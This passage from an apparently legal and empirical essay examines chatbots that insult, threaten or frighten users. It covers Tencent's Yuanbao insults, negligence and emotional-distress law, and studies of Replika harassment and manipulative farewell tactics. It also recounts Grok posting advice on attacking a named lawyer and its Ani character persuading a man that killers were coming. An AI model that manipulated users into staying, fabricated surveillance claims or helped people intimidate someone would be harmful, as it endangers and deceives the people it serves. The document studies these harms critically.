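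Tencent promised technical upgrades to prevent similar incidents, according to TechNode. About six weeks later, on Chinese New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao to make a festive image. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026), the fullest account, reports that he issued about five commands because he kept disliking the results, and that none contained banned words or suggestive phrasing. The early images were harmless, but in the last one a vulgar insult about his mother had replaced the greeting "Happy New Year, may your career be smooth".

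Tencent apologised again and attributed the insult to abnormal output during a conversation of several turns. Microsoft had likewise blamed long sessions for Bing's hostility, but five commands would have fitted within even Microsoft's strictest limit on session length. Nearly every useful conversation with a chatbot has several turns, so Tencent's account of when the fault occurred does little to explain its cause.

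The first incident weakens any claim that Tencent could not have expected the second. By February the company had notice that Yuanbao could insult a user who repeatedly asked for changes, which is what both users were doing. The recurrence doesn't prove that Tencent's first repair failed, because one insult appeared in a text reply and the other inside an image, and a filter that scans text may not read words drawn in a picture.

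The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents lists psychological harm in both cases, but that label proves nothing in a claim based on psychological injury. Its January entry, *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction*, states that the offensive language directly harmed the user. Software generated that reasoning, and the entry does not describe any distress. The OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026) adds harm to the user's dignity and personality rights, which is more convincing because an insult can harm a person's dignity without making them frightened or ill.

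### What "low-probability" means at a billion messages a day

Abusive replies can be very rare and still happen every day. Suppose that one reply in 100 million is as abusive as the one Reddy received. A service that generates a billion replies a day would then be expected to produce 10 such replies a day, or 3,650 a year. This rate is invented, since neither Google nor Tencent gave one in its public statements, but the volume is realistic. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At the same rate, that would mean 25 abusive replies a day.

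Testing before release can miss a fault this rare. If each reply has a probability *p* of being abusive, the chance of seeing at least one abusive reply in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 100 million, a company that tests a million replies has about a 1 percent chance of seeing an abusive one. It would need to test roughly 300 million to raise that chance to 95 percent.

This calculation treats every reply as equally risky, which is almost certainly wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each prompt was to produce a particular bad output, and found that much of the risk often comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to produce it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a harmful request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a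 harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. That makes the report about an extra space in Gemini prompts more believable, though the paper tested harmful requests, not homework.

The two insults Jianghan received are also hard to explain as rare, random errors. Suppose he sent 100 messages in those two hours and each reply independently had a one in 100 million chance of being abusive. The chance of two abusive replies would be about 5 in 10 trillion. Even if 50 million people had such a conversation every day, one of them would receive two insults only about once in 110 years. Either abusive replies were much more common than one in 100 million, or something about his requests made them more likely. If both insults came in one conversation, the first may also have raised the odds of the second. An average over all of Yuanbao's traffic would therefore have been a poor guide to his own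 risk, and Tencent did not publish one.

Companies can estimate the risk of such messages rather than wait for complaints. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to estimate risk at a much larger scale. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risks across 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time. However, they studied requests for dangerous chemical instructions and similar behaviour, and a billion messages is about 11,000 times as many as 90,000. Companies can also run a new model on a sample of real users' prompts before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that this gave better estimates than a set of deliberately difficult prompts for six of nine categories of forbidden content, but advises against relying on it too heavily because the errors were large.

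### A negligence claim by a frightened recipient

If a student in the United States received the same message as Reddy, was as frightened as he was, and sued the provider for negligence, the student would have to prove that the provider owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused a harm the law compensates.

**Duty** is the weakest part of the student's claim. A business generally has to take reasonable care not to injure its customers physically, but many states recognise no general duty to avoid distressing them. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), a case about people who feared cancer after toxic waste reached their wells, California's Supreme Court said that plaintiffs can usually recover for distress only if it results from the breach of some other duty. With rare exceptions, that breach must also threaten physical injury.

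**Breach.** The student would have to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under one classic test, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For a chatbot, the relevant probability is the one across the whole service, so the cost of a filter has to be compared with the harm from perhaps 3,650 abusive messages a year, even if any one user was unlikely to get one.

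The wording of the message would help the student, because a program that screens replies before they appear should have little trouble recognising "Please die" in a homework conversation. Google said that Gemini already had safety filters, so the dispute would be about how good they were. The company could argue that stricter filters would also block harmless replies. If a filter wrongly blocked one harmless reply in 10,000, a service with a billion replies a day would lose 100,000 of them, including some in conversations with people who need to talk about suicide. Evidence of earlier incidents would matter a great deal, since a company that knows of a fault has less excuse for leaving it in place. A user insulted by Yuanbao in February could make that argument more easily than one insulted in January.

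The student could easily show that the message caused the fear, especially if a witness was in the room. It would be harder to show that the company's carelessness caused the message. The student doesn't know why the model produced it and, if the company hasn't explained it, may only be able to find out by obtaining the company's records through the court. The student could argue that such messages don't occur when a company is careful, but that argument is weak because even a careful company's chatbot might produce a few. A better approach would be to prove that a reasonable filter would have blocked the message, whatever caused the model to produce it. Evidence that the student had manipulated the chatbot could reduce or defeat the claim, which is another reason the transcript is valuable.

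### The limits on claims for distress alone

Even if the student proves all of this, the harm is still stand-alone emotional harm, and American states restrict compensation for it in several ways. Some states combine these restrictions, and most make exceptions.

The oldest rule requires a physical impact, which words on a screen do not cause. In *Mitchell v. Rochester Railway* (1896), a team of horses stopped so close to a pregnant woman that she stood between their heads, and she miscarried from the shock. New York's highest court rejected her claim because the horses had not touched her. New York has since abandoned the rule, but Florida and Georgia still apply versions of it.

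The *zone of danger* test does not require physical contact, but the defendant's carelessness must have put the claimant at immediate risk of physical harm. The US Supreme Court adopted this test for railway workers' claims in *Consolidated Rail v. Gottshall* (1994). A pedestrian who jumps clear of a truck meets the test, but the student at a desk probably does not, because Gemini could not attack anyone and its message did not claim that anyone else would.

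Other courts look for a *special relationship*, or an activity in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious distress. Funeral homes that mishandle bodies are a standard example. *Johnson v. State* (1975) is closer to the student's case, because the harm came from a message. A New York hospital confused a patient with another woman of the same name and wrongly told her family that she had died. The court allowed the patient's daughter to recover damages for her distress. The student could argue that a message wishing its reader dead is just as obviously upsetting. But the hospital had taken on the task of telling patients' families about deaths, and a general-purpose chatbot that helps with a quiz has no comparable role.

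Finally, many states require *physical symptoms*. Michigan, where Reddy was studying, dropped the impact rule in *Daley v. LaCroix* (1970) but still required a "definite and objective physical injury" resulting from the distress. A racing heart and a few nights of poor sleep might not qualify. Under the second edition of the Restatement of Torts, brief and harmless reactions such as dizziness do not count, but long-continued nausea or headaches may amount to illness.

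In *Gottshall*, the Supreme Court gave three reasons for such limits: a possible flood of trivial suits, the difficulty of detecting fraudulent claims, and liability that nobody could predict or cap. These reasons apply unevenly to chatbots. Server logs can show whether a claimant invented a message, but they can't prove that a real message kept someone awake. Liability for ten messages a day wishing users dead would not ruin a large company. But a general duty to avoid distress would be hard to confine to such messages, because people also get upset when a chatbot criticises their novel or accurately explains a frightening diagnosis.

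These reasons justify some limit, but not one based on physical contact. Fear can make a person seriously ill without any contact, and the woman in *Mitchell* lost a pregnancy. Tennessee's Supreme Court took a more sensible approach in *Camper v. Minor* (1996). It dropped the special requirements and instead made plaintiffs prove a serious or severe emotional injury, supported by expert medical or scientific evidence. The European Union's new product-liability rules also cover medically recognised psychological injury.

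On the facts Reddy described, the student would probably lose in many states, and might lose even in Tennessee without a diagnosis. The outcome could change if a doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder or the shock caused a heart attack. If someone who read the message attempted suicide and was injured or died, the harm would no longer be purely emotional, and the main dispute would then be over causation. The 2026 Gavalas suit against Google, which concerns a death, is such a claim.

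The company's knowledge of the user could also matter. In *Daley*, the Michigan court measured the defendant's responsibility by the reaction of a normal person, unless the defendant knew that the claimant was unusually sensitive. A company that runs a homework chatbot usually has no sign that a user is unusually sensitive. But if a user has spent weeks telling a chatbot about their depression, the company's own records contain the warning. The argument for a special relationship becomes much stronger if the company sold the product as a source of emotional support.

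## Companion apps and the evidence on psychological harm

Companion apps are the clearest example of a product sold as a source of emotional support. Luka markets its Replika app as "the AI companion who cares", and app stores list it under health and fitness. Its users may therefore be lonely or anxious before anything goes wrong. Researchers rarely see users' private conversations, so much of the evidence consists of screenshots and complaints that users chose to publish. Experiments provide some further evidence, but they mostly test treatment much milder than a death threat.

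### What Replika users have reported

Zhang and colleagues collected 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts from the Reddit forum r/replika, covering March 2017 to March 2023. The excerpts were usually user screenshots of a few exchanges. In 658 excerpts, Replika was verbally abusive, for example by telling users that they were worthless or a failure. These made up 6.4 percent of the harmful excerpts and less than 2 percent of the whole collection. Another 1,004 excerpts contained control or manipulation, which overlap with coercive pressure. In one, Replika urged a user to leave work early to spend more time with it.

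The categories do not count direct threats separately, so they do not give a rate for them. Physical aggression accounts for 8 percent of the harmful excerpts, but it includes both simulated attacks on the user and cases such as Replika approving of a plan to hit a brother with a belt. Most of the aggression occurred in role-play. When one user typed that they were falling to the ground, Replika described shooting them in the head, and the user replied with apparent shock. Another user might have treated the same line as part of the game, and a short excerpt often does not show how the user took it.

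The overall figure of 29 percent harmful may also be too high. Two researchers read 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts and judged 454 of them (23 percent) harmful. GPT-4o then classified the other 33,390 and must have flagged nearly 30 percent of them to reach the published total. Chance is unlikely to produce such a large gap, so the model probably applied a broader standard than the researchers did. The total also doesn't measure how many users were hurt, because the researchers counted behaviour as harmful if it could plausibly hurt someone, even when the user reported no distress.

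App reviews give a better view of how users felt. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) examined 35,105 negative reviews of Replika, drawn from 154,315 English-language reviews on Google Play. A language model flagged 1,040 of the negative reviews as complaints of sexual harassment, and human readers confirmed 800. In 177 reviews, users described persistent advances, often after they had objected. Another 85 described safety measures that failed, such as when Replika ignored the word "stop" or made advances to someone who had set it to act as a brother.

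Some reviews describe something closer to a threat. Several users wrote that Replika had claimed to be watching or recording them through their cameras. These claims were probably fabricated, but users had no easy way to check. One reviewer reported numerous panic attacks, and sleepless nights because the chatbot had said it would chase them. Another, who had downloaded the app to help with anxiety, wrote that it had traumatised them.

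All of this is self-reported. Nobody examined the reviewers or compared their accounts with Luka's logs, and 317 of the 800 reviews were too vague to show what had happened. The researchers had also removed the longest reviews to save money, which may have excluded some of the most detailed accounts. The 800 reviews are about 0.5 percent of all those collected, but this is not the rate of harassment, because most people who use an app never review it.

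The complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars gained the ability to send selfies, and peaked at just under 3 percent of a month's reviews when the company, Luka, extended erotic selfies to male avatars. They fell after Luka restricted erotic role-play in early 2023. Press coverage during those months may have prompted some of the complaints, but the pattern suggests that Luka's product decisions considerably affected how often users encountered this behaviour. In 93 reviews, users complained that sexual or romantic messages led to an offer of a paid subscription, which is hard to explain as a random fault.

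### Who starts abusive exchanges

A company has a better defence if users usually start the abuse. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) examined more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots that users had shared on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used OpenAI's moderation software to score each turn for harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. About 27 percent of the conversations contained a turn that scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

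The paper concludes that users "overwhelmingly initiate harmful dialogue". Its own counts do not support this for harassment or violence. They record when each side first crossed the threshold, over the first four visible turns:

| Type of content | First crossings by users | First crossings by chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1,947 | 2,339 |
| Violence | 1,476 | 1,909 |
| Sexual content | 1,268 | 1,262 |
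| Self-harm | 164 | 70 |

Users produced more harassment and violence than chatbots only in the first turn, and chatbots produced more in each of the next three. The first turn is weak evidence of who began, because the user chose where the screenshot starts. The typical conversation in the collection had five turns, so an insult that looks unprovoked may be a reply to an earlier message that the screenshot doesn't show. Chu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to share their most extreme exchanges.

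The data are more useful for showing how chatbots responded once a user became abusive. They played along with about 45 percent of harassing messages and 60 to 70 percent of violent or sexual ones, and refused or deflected fewer than 10 percent. These figures are rough because GPT-4.1 did the sorting and was correct on only 61 percent of a sample checked by people. If they are approximately right, many users who provoke a companion chatbot will get hostility or sexual content in return. Because such provocation is foreseeable, it would be at most a partial defence, as with Bing.

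Many people on these forums found the harmful chatbot output funny. When Chu and colleagues grouped the replies to posts containing such output, humour and entertainment accounted for more than a quarter of the topics. This is a reason not to treat every hostile message as an injury. But most of the people joking had not received the messages themselves, and someone who was badly frightened might not post a screenshot for strangers to laugh at.

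### Pressure on users who say goodbye

Experiments can test cause and effect, which screenshots cannot. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to end a conversation. They first tested six companion apps by sending each one 200 goodbyes. Two of them then read the replies and identified six manipulative tactics:

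- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- claiming that the chatbot will suffer
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- using the language of physical restraint, as in a reply that describes grabbing the user's arm

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59 percent of its replies, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.AI in 26.5 percent and Chai in 13.5 percent. Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, never did. The headline average of 37 percent excludes Flourish, and the average across all six apps is 31 percent. Language of restraint, the tactic closest to a threat, appeared in about 50 of the 1,200 replies.

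No real users were involved, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and the goodbye came from a prepared list after only four exchanges. The results are good evidence that the apps readily produce such replies without a long relationship or any provocation, but weaker evidence of how often regular users receive them. Flourish's result also matters legally, because showing that a safer design was feasible usually helps a claimant who alleges a design defect. Luka could answer that a wellness app and a romantic companion are different products, but it would struggle to argue that a romantic companion has to resist nearly a third of goodbyes.

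To measure the effect on people, the researchers next had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a GPT-4-based companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered each participant with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the app test. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra messages sent (average) | Extra time (average, seconds) |
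|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claim that the chatbot will suffer | 0.93 | 42 |

All five tactics kept people talking, but enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with short, irritated replies. Guilt explained none of the effect, perhaps because people form little attachment in 15 minutes. Participants rated their feelings only after they had finished, so it is unclear whether the feelings came before the replies, and some people may have become angry because they argued with Jessie.

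De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to a manipulative message. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. About a third of those who received messages using the language of restraint reacted negatively, and one asked whether Jessie was threatening them. Yet more than 40 percent of that group replied politely, and one offered to come back later that evening. Politeness towards a machine makes it easier for an app to keep someone who has already decided to leave.

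In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint, which was the strongest tactic, worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. The researchers did not test whether conversation length changes the effect of guilt or restraint, and those tactics might become more effective over months of daily use.

In the last experiment, a new group of 1,137 adults read one of the farewells from a fictional company's app and answered questions about blame on 100-point scales. Agreement that the company deserved to be sued averaged 17 after a neutral farewell, 31 after the claim that the chatbot would suffer and 37 after the language of restraint. Ratings of the company's liability rose from 58 after the neutral farewell to about 76 after either tactic. The researchers had planned to combine the two questions into a single measure, but analysed them separately because the answers were only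 weakly correlated.

Even after the language of restraint, the average score for wanting to sue stayed well below the middle of the scale, so these results do not show that most people want to sue. The liability scores are hard to interpret because people gave a score of 58 to a company whose chatbot had said nothing objectionable. The hint kept people talking longest but did not significantly raise either measure of blame, so complaints and lawsuits may miss the most effective form of pressure.

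None of these experiments measured psychological harm. A few minutes of irritation in a paid study is not an injury, and most participants had probably never depended on a companion app. The same message might affect people differently depending on their past relationships. One participant wrote on Reddit that Jessie brought back memories of a former partner who had threatened suicide if the participant left, and of another who had hit them.

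### Does it help to know that the source is a machine?

The most thorough psychological research on whether a computer can hurt people's feelings is on social exclusion. In a computer game called Cyberball, a participant passes a ball with two other figures, who stop including the participant after a throw or two. In *How low can you go* (2004), Zadro and colleagues tried to make the exclusion too trivial to hurt by convincing participants that they were playing against a computer. It hurt about as much as when participants believed the other players were human.

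*Mobile Health Interventions*, which summarises the experiment, reports anger and a lower sense of belonging, self-esteem, control and meaning, even when the researchers told people that every throw was scripted. According to *Facing ostracism*, exclusion also hurts when catching the ball costs the player money, or when the other players supposedly belong to the Ku Klux Klan. People seem to react to exclusion before they consider whether it matters. In *The Effect of the Physical Presence of Co-Players on Perceived Ostracism*, Weschke and Niedeggen (2013) made the other players more believable by having them physically present. Participants did not report feeling any worse, but their brain responses differed, so the setting had some effect that the questionnaires did not capture.

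More recent work suggests that the effects of exclusion can depend on who or what does the excluding. *Who Ignores You Matters* describes a study in which a human, humanoid robot or industrial robot coworker included or excluded 117 participants in a manufacturing setting. Exclusion by the human had the strongest effects and exclusion by the industrial robot the weakest. A chatbot that uses a name, remembers earlier conversations and professes love is presumably closer to the human end of that range, though the study did not test one.

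Hostile words from a machine can also affect what people do. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (2019), people played a competitive game against Pepper, a humanoid robot that made either encouraging or discouraging remarks. They played less rationally when the remarks were discouraging. More than a quarter of all participants said they thought one of the robot's goals was to distract them. A change in game strategy is very different from fear or lasting distress.

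Newer experiments with language models have tested teasing and rudeness. In *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 217 people to one of five versions of a film-recommendation chatbot, including one with aggressive humour. *Robots with Attitudes* (2025) includes a preliminary study in which people read a guessing game played by either a polite chatbot or a snarky, uninterested one. Neither study tested anything like a message telling someone to die. A realistic test would raise an ethical problem, because researchers would have to frighten people with threats they believed. The evidence on serious threats will therefore probably continue to come from real incidents, where nobody controls the conditions.

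The Cyberball results need qualification before they are applied to threats. A player who never gets the ball has been left out, whether or not a person made that choice. A threat concerns something that has not happened yet, so the fear it causes depends partly on whether the recipient thinks it will happen. Knowing that a chatbot has no body and no way to find the recipient's house should reduce that fear, as it apparently did for von Hagen. Insults are closer to exclusion because they can hurt even if the recipient expects nothing further to happen.

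Knowing that the source is a machine may not make a false warning any less believable. People ask chatbots for information, so someone who would laugh at a chatbot's threat to attack them might believe its report that other people were coming to do so. Some users also doubt that they are dealing with a machine. Several Replika reviewers were convinced that employees were watching them and typing the messages, and an "AI" label will not reassure someone who thinks the label is a lie.

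### What research on human threats adds

Research on stalking shows how much damage fear can do over time. For *The Impact of Stalkers on Their Victims*, Pathé and Mullen (1997) surveyed 100 victims. Fifty-eight had received threats and 34 had suffered a physical or sexual assault. Nearly all had made major changes to their work or social lives, and 39 percent had moved house. Thirty-seven percent met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The victims were not a random sample, so these rates may be higher than among stalking victims in general.

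Threats of exposure can have similar effects without physical violence. In *Sextortion*, Wolak and Finkelhor (2016) surveyed 1,631 young adults who had been threatened with the release of sexual images. As a result of the threats, about a quarter had seen a doctor or mental-health professional, and about one in eight had moved to a new home. Nearly half said the perpetrator had carried out a threat. This survey also relied on volunteers' own accounts.

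Someone who believes that a chatbot will expose them may lose sleep, avoid people or move house for the same reasons as a victim of human extortion, but much else about the two situations differs. A stalker picks a particular person and keeps looking for them, as Counterman did when he opened new accounts each time the singer blocked him, whereas a chatbot in an app normally stops when the user deletes it. An extortionist usually has the images, but Bing's chatbot had no evident way to publish anything about von Hagen.

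A human threat is also evidence about the person who makes it. *Threats to Kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2008) followed 613 people convicted of making such threats. Within ten years, 44 percent had been convicted of a later violent offence, and 3 percent of homicide. Police can use figures like these when they decide how to protect someone. A death threat from a chatbot can't be used this way, because there is no attacker whose behaviour it could help to predict. It is evidence of a fault that may affect other users, so the company needs to hear about it even when the recipient is in no danger.

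For these reasons, nobody should apply the 37 percent rate of PTSD among Pathé and Mullen's stalking victims to people threatened by chatbots. Many of the stalking victims had faced real pursuit and violence over a long period. Deleting an app is much easier than escaping a stalker, although it is harder for a person who relies on the app for comfort. The reviewer who had wanted help with anxiety would have had to give up that help to stop the messages.

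### Perceived danger and the diagnosis of PTSD

A person's belief about how much danger they were in helps predict whether they develop PTSD. *Predictors of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder and Symptoms in Adults* (Ozer et al., 2003) combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.26 between symptoms and the belief that one's life had been at risk. The link is modest, accounting for about 7 percent of the variation in symptoms, and may partly arise because people with severe symptoms remember the event as more dangerous. Still, it is a reason to consider how much danger a person threatened by an AI system believed they were in, as well as what the system could do.

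The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, requires more than belief for a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder. A person must first have been exposed to "actual or threatened death, serious injury, or sexual violence". They can meet this *exposure criterion* by experiencing the event, witnessing it in person, learning that it happened to a close relative or friend, or having repeated or extreme contact with its details, as some police officers do. They must then have several kinds of symptoms, such as intrusive memories and avoidance, for more than a month. An earlier edition also required intense fear, helplessness or horror at the time of the event, but DSM-5 does not.

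Much threatening output would not meet the exposure criterion for post-traumatic stress disorder. A chatbot that begs a user to stay or threatens to reveal a secret is not threatening death or injury. The Gemini message wished Reddy dead but contained no threat that anyone would kill him. His phrase "a sort of post-traumatic stress" may accurately describe how he felt, but the few days of symptoms he reported would also be too short for the diagnosis.

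A direct threat to kill, or a false warning that killers are coming, is a harder case. DSM-5's exclusion of most exposure through electronic media concerns the details of traumatic events that happened to others, so it would not automatically rule out a threat that someone received on a screen. A clinician would have to decide whether death was "threatened" when nobody intended to cause it or was able to. The argument that it was is stronger if the person had good reason to believe the message, as someone robbed with a toy pistol has good reason to believe the gun is real. If the belief was a symptom of psychosis, the clinician would also have to consider whether the message caused the illness, worsened it or merely became part of it.

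A clinician might still diagnose an adjustment disorder, an anxiety disorder or depression in someone who does not meet the exposure criterion for PTSD, since none of these requires a threat of death. These diagnoses can matter in court because rules such as Tennessee's require expert evidence of a serious emotional injury, not specifically of PTSD. A claimant who insists on a PTSD diagnosis may weaken a good case by inviting a dispute over the exposure criterion, which such rules do not require them to meet.

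### Judging how serious a case is

A company, regulator or court needs to tell a nasty joke from a serious injury, and the evidence above points to seven factors for doing so. The table applies these factors to the case of the Replika reviewer who reported panic attacks after the chatbot said it would chase them.

| Factor | What makes a case more serious | The Replika reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | The reader had reason to believe that the harm could happen | An app cannot chase anyone, but the reviewer felt unsafe |
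| Specificity | The message gives an act, a time or a place | It announced an act, but the review mentions no time or place |
| Personal knowledge | The message includes the reader's address, relatives or secrets | The review does not mention any |
| Duration | The messages or their effects continue | The chatbot made repeated disturbing remarks, and the reviewer lost several nights' sleep |
| Vulnerability | The reader is young, ill, isolated, a past victim of abuse or dependent on the product | Unknown |
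| Actions taken | The reader called the police, moved, missed work or armed themselves | The review does not mention any |
| Diagnosed injury | A clinician found a disorder and connected it to the messages | The review mentions panic attacks but no diagnosis |

The case is potentially serious but unconfirmed. The reviewer describes repeated remarks, panic attacks and lost sleep, which would be more serious than a single rude reply. But the only source is a short review, which the researchers reworded to protect the reviewer's privacy. Luka's logs should show what the chatbot wrote, how often it made such remarks, and whether it used anything the reviewer had told it. The company could also ask the reviewer's age and whether they are safe now. A medical record from before the conversations would help to show whether the panic attacks were new.

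Adding up points for each factor would be a mistake, because one factor can outweigh the rest. A vague threat may be very serious if the reader is a twelve-year-old who believes it, while a detailed threat that includes a home address may do little harm to an engineer who knows where the model found it. Credibility also needs two separate judgments. Whether a reasonable person could have believed the message matters more in deciding if the company should have prevented it, and whether this reader did believe it matters more in measuring the harm.

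A person's actions after a threatening message are often better evidence of harm than their description of how they felt. Someone who calls the police at three in the morning or pays to stay in a hotel because of the message has gone to trouble or expense, usually before thinking about a lawsuit. Records can confirm either action. The absence of such actions proves little, though, because many frightened people tell nobody, and a user who depends on a companion app may respond by talking to it more.

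The amount of proof needed depends on the decision. A company should contact a frightened user, preserve the logs and look for the fault without waiting for a diagnosis, since little is lost if the report turns out to be exaggerated. A court should ask for much more before it awards damages for psychiatric injury, including the full conversation and an independent clinical assessment. The Replika reviewer's account easily justifies those steps by the company, but it could not support an award of damages without further evidence.

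## Grok's violent posts and false warnings of killers

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted advice on the social network X about how to attack Will Stancil, a lawyer in Minnesota. In mid-August, a Grok character called Ani told Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland, that people were coming to kill him. Both cases left better evidence than a short app review, because Grok posted about Stancil in public and Hourican recorded many of his conversations. In both cases the supposed danger came from other people, and the chatbot did not say that it would hurt anyone itself.

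### The posts about Will Stancil

Stancil, then 39, had run for local office as a Democrat and often argued about politics on X. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that Stancil opened his phone that Tuesday to find Grok posting instructions, to an audience of millions, for breaking into his house and assaulting him. The Advocate's *Elon Musk's Grok AI gave instructions how to rob and rape* adds that the instructions covered sexual violence and included a reminder to stay within the law. Stancil said in a Minnesota Star Tribune interview, included in the AI Incident Database, that hundreds of users had asked for violent material about him.

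These posts don't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of threatening output. Grok helped other people to intimidate Stancil, which is closest to what Zhang and colleagues call a "facilitator". It did not say it would attack him or warn him about anyone. Unlike the Bing and Gemini messages, these posts came from requests by people who may well have meant to frighten someone. A user who publicly asks for a plan to attack a named man probably realises that the man could take it as a threat, so *Counterman* would not necessarily protect that user. But a request to a chatbot is not clearly a statement that the user intends violence, and many users would say they were joking or testing Grok.

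Stancil could not stop the posts by closing an app, because he was not the one talking to Grok. Warning Grok's users that AI makes mistakes would not have helped him either. The posts reached strangers who disliked him, any of whom could have acted on the advice.

Saeedy reports that Stancil was considering legal action against X, though no lawsuit appears in that month's coverage. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects American platforms from liability for what their users post, would probably cover the users' requests. But Grok's replies came from the company's own software, and in 2025 courts had not settled whether the law protects such text. Stancil would also have faced the limits on claims for distress alone, although advice on attacking a man at home is closer to physical danger than a message wishing a student dead.

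### xAI's explanation

Grok stopped posting text that afternoon and then stopped posting images, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Neither X nor its parent company, xAI, answered NPR's request for comment. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that late on Friday 11 July, xAI apologised through Grok's account for "horrific behavior", which had also included antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler.

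In its apology, which The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts* quotes, xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot, meaning code that runs before the language model generates its reply. The update was live for 16 hours and contained outdated code that made Grok too susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones. According to Dataconomy, the instructions at fault told Grok to "tell it like it is" and to "reflect the tone and context of the post". xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it restored Grok's account that Saturday.

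This explanation is far more informative than Google's "non-sensical" or Tencent's "low-probability anomaly". Like OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o rollback that spring, it identifies a specific change and explains how that change could have caused the behaviour. It is also plausible, since a chatbot that copies the tone of the posts it answers will write its worst replies to the most vicious users.

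xAI's explanation is incomplete. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That may be true of the instructions, but the model still generated the advice about Stancil. A model that reliably refused to help plan an attack on a named person would have refused regardless of tone. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also told Grok over the 4 July weekend, days before the posts, not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. That instruction may help explain the praise for Hitler, but it has little to do with advice on burglary.

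### Adam Hourican's two weeks with Ani

Ani, an animated companion character in the Grok app, speaks to users in a woman's voice. In May 2026 the BBC published an investigation based on interviews with 14 people who had experienced delusions after using AI. One of them was Hourican, a father in his 50s who lives alone and had downloaded Grok out of curiosity. After his cat died in early August 2025, he became "hooked" on Ani, which he found very kind. He was soon talking to it for up to five hours a day, according to PC Gamer's *A Grok chatbot convinced someone it had become sentient*.

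Within days, Ani claimed that it could feel and that Hourican could help it become fully conscious. It also said xAI was watching them. It claimed to have read the logs of xAI meetings and listed the executives and junior staff who had supposedly discussed him. Hourican searched for the names online and found they belonged to real people. Ani then said xAI had hired a company in Northern Ireland to follow him. That company was also real.

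The names were the part of the story that he could check, and he took these matches as evidence that the story was true. The matches showed only that the names were genuine, and a model can produce genuine names from its training data or a web search without having seen any meeting logs.

Two coincidences made the story more convincing. A large drone hovered over Hourican's house, and Ani said it belonged to the surveillance company. He filmed the drone and gave the BBC the video. Then his phone stopped accepting his passcode, which he still cannot explain. Two weeks into their conversations, Ani said it was fully conscious and could develop a cure for cancer, which it already knew had killed both his parents.

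Late one night in mid-August, Ani told Hourican that people were coming to silence him and shut it down. "I'm telling you, they will kill you if you don't act now", it said, adding that they would make his death look like suicide. Tangermann's *Grok Convinces Man to Arm Himself Because Assassins Are Coming* quotes more of the recording, in which Ani gave the drone's call sign, its altitude and its last position, 300 yards west of the house. At 3 am Hourican was sitting at his kitchen table with a knife, a hammer and his phone. He picked up the hammer, played a Frankie Goes to Hollywood song to psych himself up, and went outside, where he found the street empty.

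Some weeks later he read news stories about people with similar experiences, and he slowly stopped believing what Ani had told him. He told the BBC that if a van had been parked outside that night, he would have smashed its front window. xAI did not respond to the BBC's request for comment. In April 2026 Musk had shared a post about delusions among ChatGPT users with the words "Major problem", but he had not publicly addressed the problem with Grok.

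The case is serious by almost every factor that applied to the Replika reviewer. The warning was specific, used information Ani had about Hourican, and followed two weeks of preparation, and he armed himself because of it. The missing factor is a diagnosed injury, which the BBC does not report.

### Why a false warning can frighten more than a direct threat

Von Hagen knew that Bing's chatbot could not carry out its threats, but Ani's story did not depend on what Ani itself could do.

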